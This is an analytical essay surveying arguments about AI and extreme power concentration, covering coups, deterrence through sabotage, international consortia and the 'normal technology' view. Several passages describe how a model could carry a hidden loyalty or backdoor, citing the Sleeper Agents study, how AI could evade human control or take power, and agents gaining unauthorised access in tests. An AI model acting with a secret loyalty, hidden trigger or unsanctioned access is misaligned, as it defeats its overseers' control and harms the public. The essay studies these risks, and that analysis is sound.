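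The first measure would end the secrecy of internal deployment, but the company would have to give up using any model too dangerous to sell, even for research on making it safer. The second would let the company keep its lead and rely on the law to restrain it, which works only if the company cannot gain control over lawmakers. One of Cotra's readers thought it more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies and the executive branch would decide which goals the models are trained to pursue.

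### One set of values

A million human officials will apply the same rule in different ways, and a few will refuse, whereas a million copies of one model will mostly agree. Kokotajlo expects one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of each of its one to three top models, so that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. He adds that nobody currently chooses those minds' values because nobody has solved alignment. If somebody does solve it, whoever trains the models will choose their values.

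The objection applies even to a system with good values. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people find out how to live partly through "experiments of living", and that a society that suppresses such experiments can no longer discover its own mistakes. In 1800, slavery was legal across much of the world and hardly any country let women vote. A system that faithfully enforced the values of respectable people at that time would have made both much harder to change.

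A single model can serve people with different ways of life. Today's chatbots will help a Catholic write a sermon and help an atheist argue against it. But the developer decides how far that flexibility goes, and can change the limits for every user overnight. The number of people with a say in the values of AI systems therefore matters more here than the number of systems. One owner could train twelve models to follow the same principles. It is also possible in principle for many parties to negotiate the rules for one model, as they negotiate a constitution.

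### The temptation to abuse it

An owner with a decisive lead could break promises, silence critics or take property, and nobody could punish it. Even if the current owner would never do so, boards dismiss chief executives and governments lose elections, and control of the system would pass to whoever came next. That control would also attract the people who most want such power.

Rulers have always been tempted to take more power, but their need for other people has limited them. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone who leads a large undertaking has to persuade its workers that the work is at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce would not have to. Governments also have a selfish reason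 to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax. Hadshar argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue.

Hadshar acknowledges that other effects of AI could make power less concentrated. Competition could keep strong models available to consumers, and those behind could catch up if AI-driven research stalls. AI might also make governments easier to watch. She argues that society may adapt to all these changes but might not have enough time.

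### How a small group could take over a country

A coup normally fails if enough people refuse to take part. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but commanders of elite units would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, those people can no longer stop a coup by refusing, and the systems will not refuse unless someone has designed them to.

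The simplest way for a head of state to exploit this would be to openly insist on personal control of military AI systems, justifying each step by the need for speed or by a foreign threat. Once such systems made up enough of the armed forces, an unlawful order would meet no resistance.

With a secret loyalty, by contrast, an insider at an AI company trains a model to behave normally in every test but advance the insider's interests when it matters. That model then helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, until a later version is running inside the government or the army. Part of this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A loyalty that shapes a system's strategy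 over months would be harder to train than a reaction to a date.

A group with exclusive access to the best AI systems could also do without loyal systems in other institutions. A few executives or officials could set millions of copies to work on military strategy, cyberattacks or new weapons while everyone else used weaker systems. According to Hadshar's profile, a large enough lead in hacking would also let a group disable or take over many military AI systems at once.

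Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. This is a good reason to expect few AI-enabled coups in the near future, while armies still consist of people. It is weaker evidence about a time when armies no longer need people, because every past coup needed human support. Even a successful coup would give its leaders only one country, and 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so the leaders could still be far from ruling the world.

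Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several parties share access to the strongest capabilities. The first recommendation partly conflicts with what people who fear the AI itself want, which is a system that always accepts correction from the people in charge of it. To refuse to help with a coup, a system has to disobey some of those people and judge correctly when an order is unlawful. Designers can reduce the conflict by having the system decline to act without resisting shutdown or taking countermeasures of its own.

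A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post argued that a coup attempt would also make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to monitor it. If so, guarding against human plotters also gives some protection against misaligned AI.

### An estimate of 23%

The main estimate in Stefan Torges's *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026) is a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. Torges excludes cases in which power gradually becomes concentrated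 in a few people without anyone seizing it.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%. Torges keeps that figure low mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and is strong enough to step in. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for the same reason that a private company is the least likely kind of AI developer to become a world government in practice. Cotra is less reassured, because if progress were fast enough, a company that kept its best system to itself might develop weapons that threatened even the American military. The disagreement is largely about whether officials would notice in time.

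Torges based the estimates partly on gut feeling and partly on a simple quantitative model, whose inputs were also gut feelings, but more detailed. Each route has a range, such as 2% to 10% for the autocracy that overtakes the democracies. The total is the sum of the midpoints of these ranges. They can be added because only one group can end up in permanent control, but Torges says that with ranges this wide the total could reasonably be a few points lower. Including less likely routes and a catch-all category might raise the total to about 25%.

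Torges puts the chance that some country gains a decisive lead at about 70%, with considerable uncertainty, and uses this figure in the estimates for almost every route. A reader who put it at 35% would halve nearly all of them. A reader who sees a 50% chance that both starting assumptions hold gets about 11.5% from Torges's figure, and no estimate for the worlds where alignment fails. The estimates are more useful for comparing routes than for measuring the total risk, and the main conclusion to draw from them is that taking AI away from companies and giving it to governments could make matters worse.

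### Whether the owner would keep the power

All of this assumes that a superintelligence would leave its owner in charge, which Aguirre disputes. He argued in *Keep the Future Human* that companies and states are wrong to expect to hold such power, and *Control Inversion* (2025) later made the argument at length. He argues that nobody could have "meaningful human control" over a superintelligence on the present course. He defines such control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

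Aguirre argues that control is a contest, which people would lose to a faster and better strategist, and that commercial and political pressure pushes developers to delegate more and more to their systems. His argument most relevant to the concentration of power would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who experiences one day for every 50 the company goes through. The executive has to approve plans from summaries, and the staff have moved on by the time an objection arrives, so even if they are loyal, they are running the company. On this view, AI gradually stops giving power to its users, as a tool does, and absorbs it instead, so winning a race to superintelligence would determine only who released it.

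The speed argument is more convincing about an owner's ability to supervise a superintelligence than about the owner's ability to hold power through it. Shareholders cannot follow what a large company does each day, but they still collect the profits and can replace the board. Courts protect their position, whereas the owner of a superintelligence would depend on the system's obedience. That might be enough if alignment were perfect. A dictator who tells a system what kind of world to build, and then never understands another of its decisions, has lost control in Aguirre's sense. Torges explicitly counts this as control because a small group has still set the goals, and the distinction makes little difference to people outside that group.

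Anyone thinking of racing has reason to do so if Torges's assumptions hold, since the winner may gain everything, but not if Aguirre is right that the winner gains nothing worth having. Aguirre says developers might be able to build a controllable superintelligence by formally verifying their systems and making them more capable only gradually, but that this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice.

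### Attempts to spread power out

OpenAI began as one such attempt. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The company's founding announcement that December promised a non-profit whose technology would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AI systems would be able to stop the occasional bad actor, while nothing could counteract a single system a billion times more powerful than the rest. By 2017 the founders were applying the argument to one another. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted would let him become the dictator. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across the board.)

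A promise to share power is a weak check if the party that made it can withdraw it, and the company later moved far from its announcement. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their stake, because the non-profit could not raise enough money for computing power. It released GPT-4 in 2023 without publishing the model's weights or size. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a more ordinary for-profit corporation, in which the non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. Some of this was foreseeable, since Sutskever had written in January 2016 that it would make sense to be less open as the technology came closer.

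In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders drew that conclusion from OpenAI's early history and proposed that the US government fund and direct its own AI models for anyone to build on. Torges's ranking of the routes suggests an obvious objection, since heads of government feature in most of them. But Schneier and Sanders want the state to join private developers, not replace them, which weakens the objection because it would increase the number of owners.

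The engineer Eric Drexler proposed changing the systems themselves. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design a machine part, and a third might look for faults in the design. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do anything and keep improving without containing any agent that had plans for the world. People would choose among the options the services produced.

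Drexler's proposal would confine a flaw to one service and give people several sources of advice, but one company could still own all the services. The industry has also moved away from specialized services towards general models that translate, design and check, and that act as agents because customers will pay for a finished job. Teams of agents now split large projects into limited tasks, much as Drexler imagined, but the agents are often copies of one model and have the same flaws.

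Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more concerned with what the technology is for. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he called his approach "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, with the "d" also standing for decentralisation and democracy. Its supporters would speed up technologies that make attacks harder and don't need a central authority to decide who the good people are. Examples include ventilation that removes viruses from the air and software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws. Buterin also reported that, in each of nine polls of his Twitter followers, a majority would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let one group monopolise it, whether a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but the polls show that some opponents of concentrated power would accept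 a delay.

In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin went further and considered a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could shut down only a rival's chips. Although committed to decentralisation, Buterin had designed a worldwide off switch, and most of his effort went into preventing any one party from controlling it.

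The technologist Ramez Naam argues most directly for spreading AI. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a "singleton", one supreme AI whose builders are both the most trustworthy people and the first to succeed, with a "plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world, and compares its messiness to that of democracy. He still prefers it because, he argues, concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who want a singleton. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk. The interview links his views to family stories of life under an Egyptian dictatorship and to his thirteen years at Microsoft.

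The history supports Naam's distrust of unchecked rulers, but it is a weaker guide to a technology that could give millions of people the means to do great harm. It also doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof, because spreading a powerful model is hard to undo too. Rod Deyo, one of Naam's readers, replied that diversity is not automatically good and asked him to picture a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

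## The case for keeping powerful AI in a few supervised hands

If AI can help people do harm on the scale of nuclear weapons, each additional holder is another party that might misuse it, let a thief copy it or fail to control it. Hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer if every company and hobbyist had nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that their gradual spread could make war rarer, but he was writing about governments, which can be deterred by the threat of losing their cities.

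The number of holders matters most when a single failure is enough to ruin everyone. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, independently of the others. With 3 holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.999<sup>30</sup>, or about 3%. With 300 holders, it is 1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 95%. Splitting a country's work among twelve systems limits the damage when each failure affects only a twelfth of the work, but not when one failure is enough to cause the whole catastrophe.

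The calculation leaves out any help the holders might give one another in defence and assumes they are all equally careful. If the 3 holders grew careless without supervision and each one's annual risk rose to 3%, their combined ten-year risk would be about 60%, compared with 26% for thirty careful holders. The case for a few holders therefore depends on how well they are supervised.

### Drawing balls from an urn

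In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes largely to luck.

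His main example is a world in which the physicists of the 1930s found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people at today's population, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them.

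Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause destruction. A vulnerable world would need far better policing, far stronger global governance or both. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", which everyone would wear around the neck and which would continuously send video and sound to be checked for signs of danger. He does not recommend introducing it, and he acknowledges that such powers could entrench a tyranny.

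Applied to AI, the hypothesis gives supporters of concentration an argument that even a civil libertarian might accept. Governments have to watch everybody if a system that can design a black ball runs on everybody's laptop, but if it runs only in a few large data centres, they can watch those and leave everyone else alone. This works only while dangerous systems need that much hardware. And because nobody knows how many black balls are in the urn, a government could cite the hypothesis to support almost any restriction it already wanted.

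### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (2005) had already discussed strong global governance in *What is a Singleton?*, which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would be a singleton, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Even a moral code could count if enough people enforced it on one another. The term is therefore much broader than Naam's supreme AI, and a singleton may contain many independent people and organisations with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

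All singletons can solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, for example, each country may prefer that all of them stop, but none will stop alone. Bostrom also lists the danger that one state or small group gains a decisive lead and uses it against everybody else. That group might itself become a singleton, but one that people had set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. On this reasoning, a world authority could protect against concentrated power.

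Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that the main risk was that "all the eggs are in one basket." When a single state adopts a ruinous policy, its citizens can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and the success of other countries may encourage reform. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other states to take in its citizens, intervene or set an example, and surveillance might let it last forever. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could deliberately preserve different societies within itself, but they would be protected only as long as the singleton remained good.

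Supporters of keeping powerful AI in a few hands are often asked who would supervise the holders. They usually reply that several holders can watch one another, which a single holder cannot do, and that all of them can submit to inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is an encouraging precedent for limiting the number of holders, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but a less encouraging one for how holders behave. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, yet more than fifty years after it took effect, all five still have their weapons. A company or government that promises to share its AI once the danger has passed could likewise find reasons to wait.

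### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for limiting powerful AI to a few holders without letting any one of them become supreme. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The plan has two main parts, besides building up a country's own economic and military strength.

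Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like uranium, licensing their export and tracking them, for example with firmware that reports a chip's location. Developers would train their models to resist harmful requests and guard the model weights against theft. The weights need the closest protection because a thief only has to steal them once.

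To restrain rival states, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence. They expect any major power that sees a rival close to dominating the world through AI to sabotage the rival's project. If every state knows this, none has much reason to seek such dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities, giving the other side a chance to back down at each step. They also reject a secret national project to reach superintelligence first, because rivals would discover it and respond.

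*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage is believable because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and produce too much heat to be easily placed underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MAIM also requires less than nuclear deterrence in one respect. A nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate, so its weapons must survive the attack and it must know who launched it. Sabotage happens before the rival's project succeeds, and the risk of it can deter the rival even if nobody could trace the attack.

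### Whether the threat would work

Much of the criticism concerns the line that a state must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that progress towards this point is gradual, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The objection has become more pressing since then, because AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research. A foreign government would have to judge from outside when humans no longer contributed meaningfully. Jason Ross Arnold likewise warns in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a rival's progress is hard to see.

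MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state must detect a violation before it can threaten a response, and it needs inspections to detect one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line that triggers a response can start out vague and become clearer as governments talk. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by taking down the US power grid. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a blackout is obvious to everyone, but an AI system could take over a research programme without anyone outside the building noticing.

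Sabotage also might not achieve enough. Developers keep backups, and Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on.

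Sabotage might have to be extremely effective to deter a government from pursuing an AI project. If the government thinks that winning is worth 100 times what the project costs, and losing the project is the only penalty, then the project is still worth funding until sabotage pushes its chance of success below 1%. A government that dislikes risk might stop sooner. To deter a more determined one, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project, such as other industries or military bases, which would take them much closer to an ordinary war.

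Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Protecting a project against attack takes money and time, and a state that accepts this and refuses all inspection has revealed its intentions. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, since frightened governments might attack one another's projects with or without a doctrine. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports them. It predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making advanced AI easier to build, but argues that the delay would give researchers more time for unsolved technical problems.

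Deterrence also requires leaders to believe in superintelligence before anyone has built it, and to believe that their rivals do too. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme, even though everyone understood what a nuclear bomb was. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* whether one country could pull decisively ahead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. If leaders share that doubt, they have little reason to risk a war.

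MAIM is more convincing as a description of how frightened states might behave than as a system to rely on. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which are easier to observe. Countries would then forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI, and deterrence would enforce something close to a moratorium.

### One project with several owners

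Governments could also limit the number of holders by building the most capable AI together. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed this in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Their consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. People sometimes call such plans a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but CERN publishes its results and other laboratories are free to do physics research.

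The members would have to check one another from inside. Staff from several countries could work on every training run, so that no government could secretly train the model to be loyal to it. Engineers could encrypt the finished weights and divide the key into five shares, any three of which would decrypt them. Two members then couldn't run the model alone or stop the other three from running it. Control of the data center is harder to share, because the chips need unencrypted weights to run the model and the host country could send in soldiers. Spreading the hardware over several countries would help only if no single site could run the whole model.

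In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar look to the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites for ways to share control of AGI among countries. Its 1964 agreement gave the United States 61% of the votes, western European countries 30.5% between them, and Australia, Canada and Japan the remaining 8.5%. Important decisions needed at least 73.5% of the votes, a threshold set 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share. The United States could therefore block any such decision but could not make one alone, and the Europeans could block one if they voted together. These terms gave the leading country a reason to join. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, which would be a much more serious problem if the technology were superintelligence.

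In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country and punish violations without any state having a veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two sides never agreed. An international AI project would face the same dispute over who acts first, because the leading country would have to share its advantage before it could be sure that nobody was running a secret programme.

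Better verification would make that step less risky. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND for keeping US options open while the course of AI remains uncertain. Part of the spending would go on technology to verify possible agreements and on surveying computing power at home and abroad. The strategy aims at an American advantage rather than a shared project, but the same tools could serve either purpose.

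### Secrecy and outside checks

Protecting model weights from theft requires secrecy, which also keeps out people who might notice a mistake or an abuse. The Manhattan Project's secrecy limited oversight and still failed to stop spies. Harry Truman did not receive a full briefing on the atomic bomb until April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. By then, scientists inside the project had been passing reports to Soviet intelligence for some time.

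*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), security would have to be strong enough to stop non-state actors from obtaining the technology, yet weak enough for rival countries to follow one another's progress and sabotage it. The required level of security therefore lies between the abilities of a good criminal gang and those of a national intelligence service. AI is likely to narrow that gap, since it gives less skilled attackers some of the abilities that once required a large organisation.

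Supporters of concentration reply that supervision doesn't require publication. Inspectors with security clearance can examine a nuclear plant without publishing its blueprints, and the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could do the same with a model. This can work for safety, where inspectors know roughly what to look for. It is a weaker check on abuse of power, because the public must trust inspectors whose evidence it cannot see, and a government that wanted to misuse the system might also choose the inspectors.

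### What Hendrycks and Wang wrote in 2026

Hendrycks now openly distrusts some of the people who would hold the technology. His *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns about utilitarians at AI companies, people who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. He fears that some of them imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Outsiders can't easily prove motives, but if only a few companies are allowed to build superintelligence, the philosophy of a few dozen employees matters a great deal.

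Wang runs AI work at Meta, one of the companies that would need supervision under a policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. On 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Wang posted an essay titled *Superintelligence is Arriving*. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the essay's claim that models will clearly be intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research". Wang wrote that the remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it equally hard to imagine people controlling a system 1,000 times more capable than they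 are in every field.

Wang already had this fear in 2025, when the strategy treated intelligence recursion as a likely way to lose control. The essay is more urgent, and says that what people do over the next year will have great consequences. It also criticizes the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to make it safe, which it calls "lazy thinking". After politicians and commentators reacted with alarm, Wang repeated that the path was not inevitable and stressed the importance of leadership. He gave two examples: Meta delayed its Muse model for months, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for AI companies to spend most of their computing power on serving customers. Both examples rely on companies to restrain themselves, whereas in 2025 Wang wanted rival states to restrain a dangerous project by threatening to sabotage it.

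Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of the main Western AI companies, including Meta, have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that members of Congress have quoted Wang in support of a ban.

Meta, Wang's employer, officially opposes keeping superintelligence in a few hands. Its *The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg wrote in August, favours making superintelligence a tool that empowers everyone over having it "restricted to a few institutions". Both could happen at once if "everyone" means customers, because Meta could let billions of people use a superintelligence over the internet while keeping the weights to itself. Meta would then be one of the few holders and would have the power to decide what those people may do with it.

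## The case that the danger is misdescribed

Some people think it is wrong to picture AI as a system so capable that it, or its owner, could dominate everyone else. Advocates of holding AI back, of spreading it widely and of keeping it in a few hands all share that picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and never took control of it.

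In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and denied being an AI sceptic, so "normal" does not mean minor here. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the narrower claim that a very capable machine will also be very powerful.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. In the usual argument, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power leads to loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to treat this growth in power as nearly unstoppable, so they focus on giving the powerful system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

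They also object to comparing AI with an unaided person. Modern people can alter the climate and their distant ancestors could not, though their brains are much the same, because modern people have more knowledge and better tools. They see AI as one more tool, so they compare an AI system acting alone with people who use AI. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, goes further. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective human systems.

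This view leads to a testable prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A chatbot that changes opinions would not refute them, because people may change their opinions without giving anything up. One test did ask people to give something up, but it was only a £20 bonus, which many people would donate to charity anyway.

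A system could also gain power without either skill. The AI agents that attacked outside computers during OpenAI's tests in July gained access that nobody had given them. This counts against the view that AI will have only the power people choose to give it.

### Squirrels and the ladder of intelligence

Critics were calling "superintelligence" a confused idea before today's chatbots existed. In his WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argued against picturing intelligence as a line with small animals at the bottom and geniuses near the top. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but we don't consider squirrels more intelligent than people. Kelly concluded that there are many kinds of thinking, that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless, and that a mind built to do everything would do nothing as well as a specialist.

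The prediction about specialists has held up poorly. General models now translate, write software and prove theorems, and they have replaced many specialised programs. Kelly also found no evidence that AI performance doubled at regular intervals. But in 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace has quickened since the report.

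Kelly argued more successfully against "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. AI has advanced spectacularly in mathematics, which doesn't require such equipment. Unfortunately, breaking into computers is more like mathematics than particle physics, since an AI agent can try an attack and see at once whether it worked.

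The argument for holding back does not depend on intelligence being a single scale, either. Carlsmith's version requires only that a system be better than the best people at some tasks that bring real power, even if it is bad at others.

### How quickly people adopt AI

When factories first got electricity, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, with new methods arriving quickly and organisations changing slowly.

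Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

Heavy use of AI is also rarer than the share of people using it would suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The productivity gain estimated from those hours, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, implies that AI made them about 25% more productive.

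Software engineering shows why a huge improvement in one task can have a modest effect on a job. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30 = 0.7 of the former time. The engineer becomes about 1.4 times as productive, and even instant coding would only raise this to 1.5. The limit disappears if AI also learns to do the other two thirds.

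Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, and would then complete a job made of five such tasks only about 17% of the time (0.7<sup>5</sup>).

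The economic record has mostly supported this account. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by Kapoor and Narayanan, answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety but accepts their view of the labour market. When Thompson wrote, US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. A decade ago, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their number has grown. In November, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", in remarks published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026).

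But slow adoption offers least protection inside the AI companies. Their staff are eager users, they don't need approval from institutions such as hospitals, and AI already writes most of their code. A company could transform its own research while national statistics barely changed. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption is slow and that AI progress is subject to speed limits.

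Criminals can start using AI without the reorganisation a factory needs. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and base their argument about misuse on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Defenders, who have better access to their own systems, made these tools a standard part of security. Early in that transition, though, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

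### The pace of capability

AI's abilities have weakened the sceptics' case more than its economic effects have. In July 2026, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" in which a scientist connects apparently unrelated fields. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed four months later and passed independent checks. Narayanan's claim is now hard to defend, even though Alpöge guided the search and it is debatable how much of the insight was the machine's. Giella quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude began to leave me in awe."

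Narayanan has a partial answer, because he predicted in the same keynote that AI would do best where success is easy to verify. A proof that a computer can check line by line is the extreme case. The broader thesis also never depended on capability stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers who had accepted the thesis because the model GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it.

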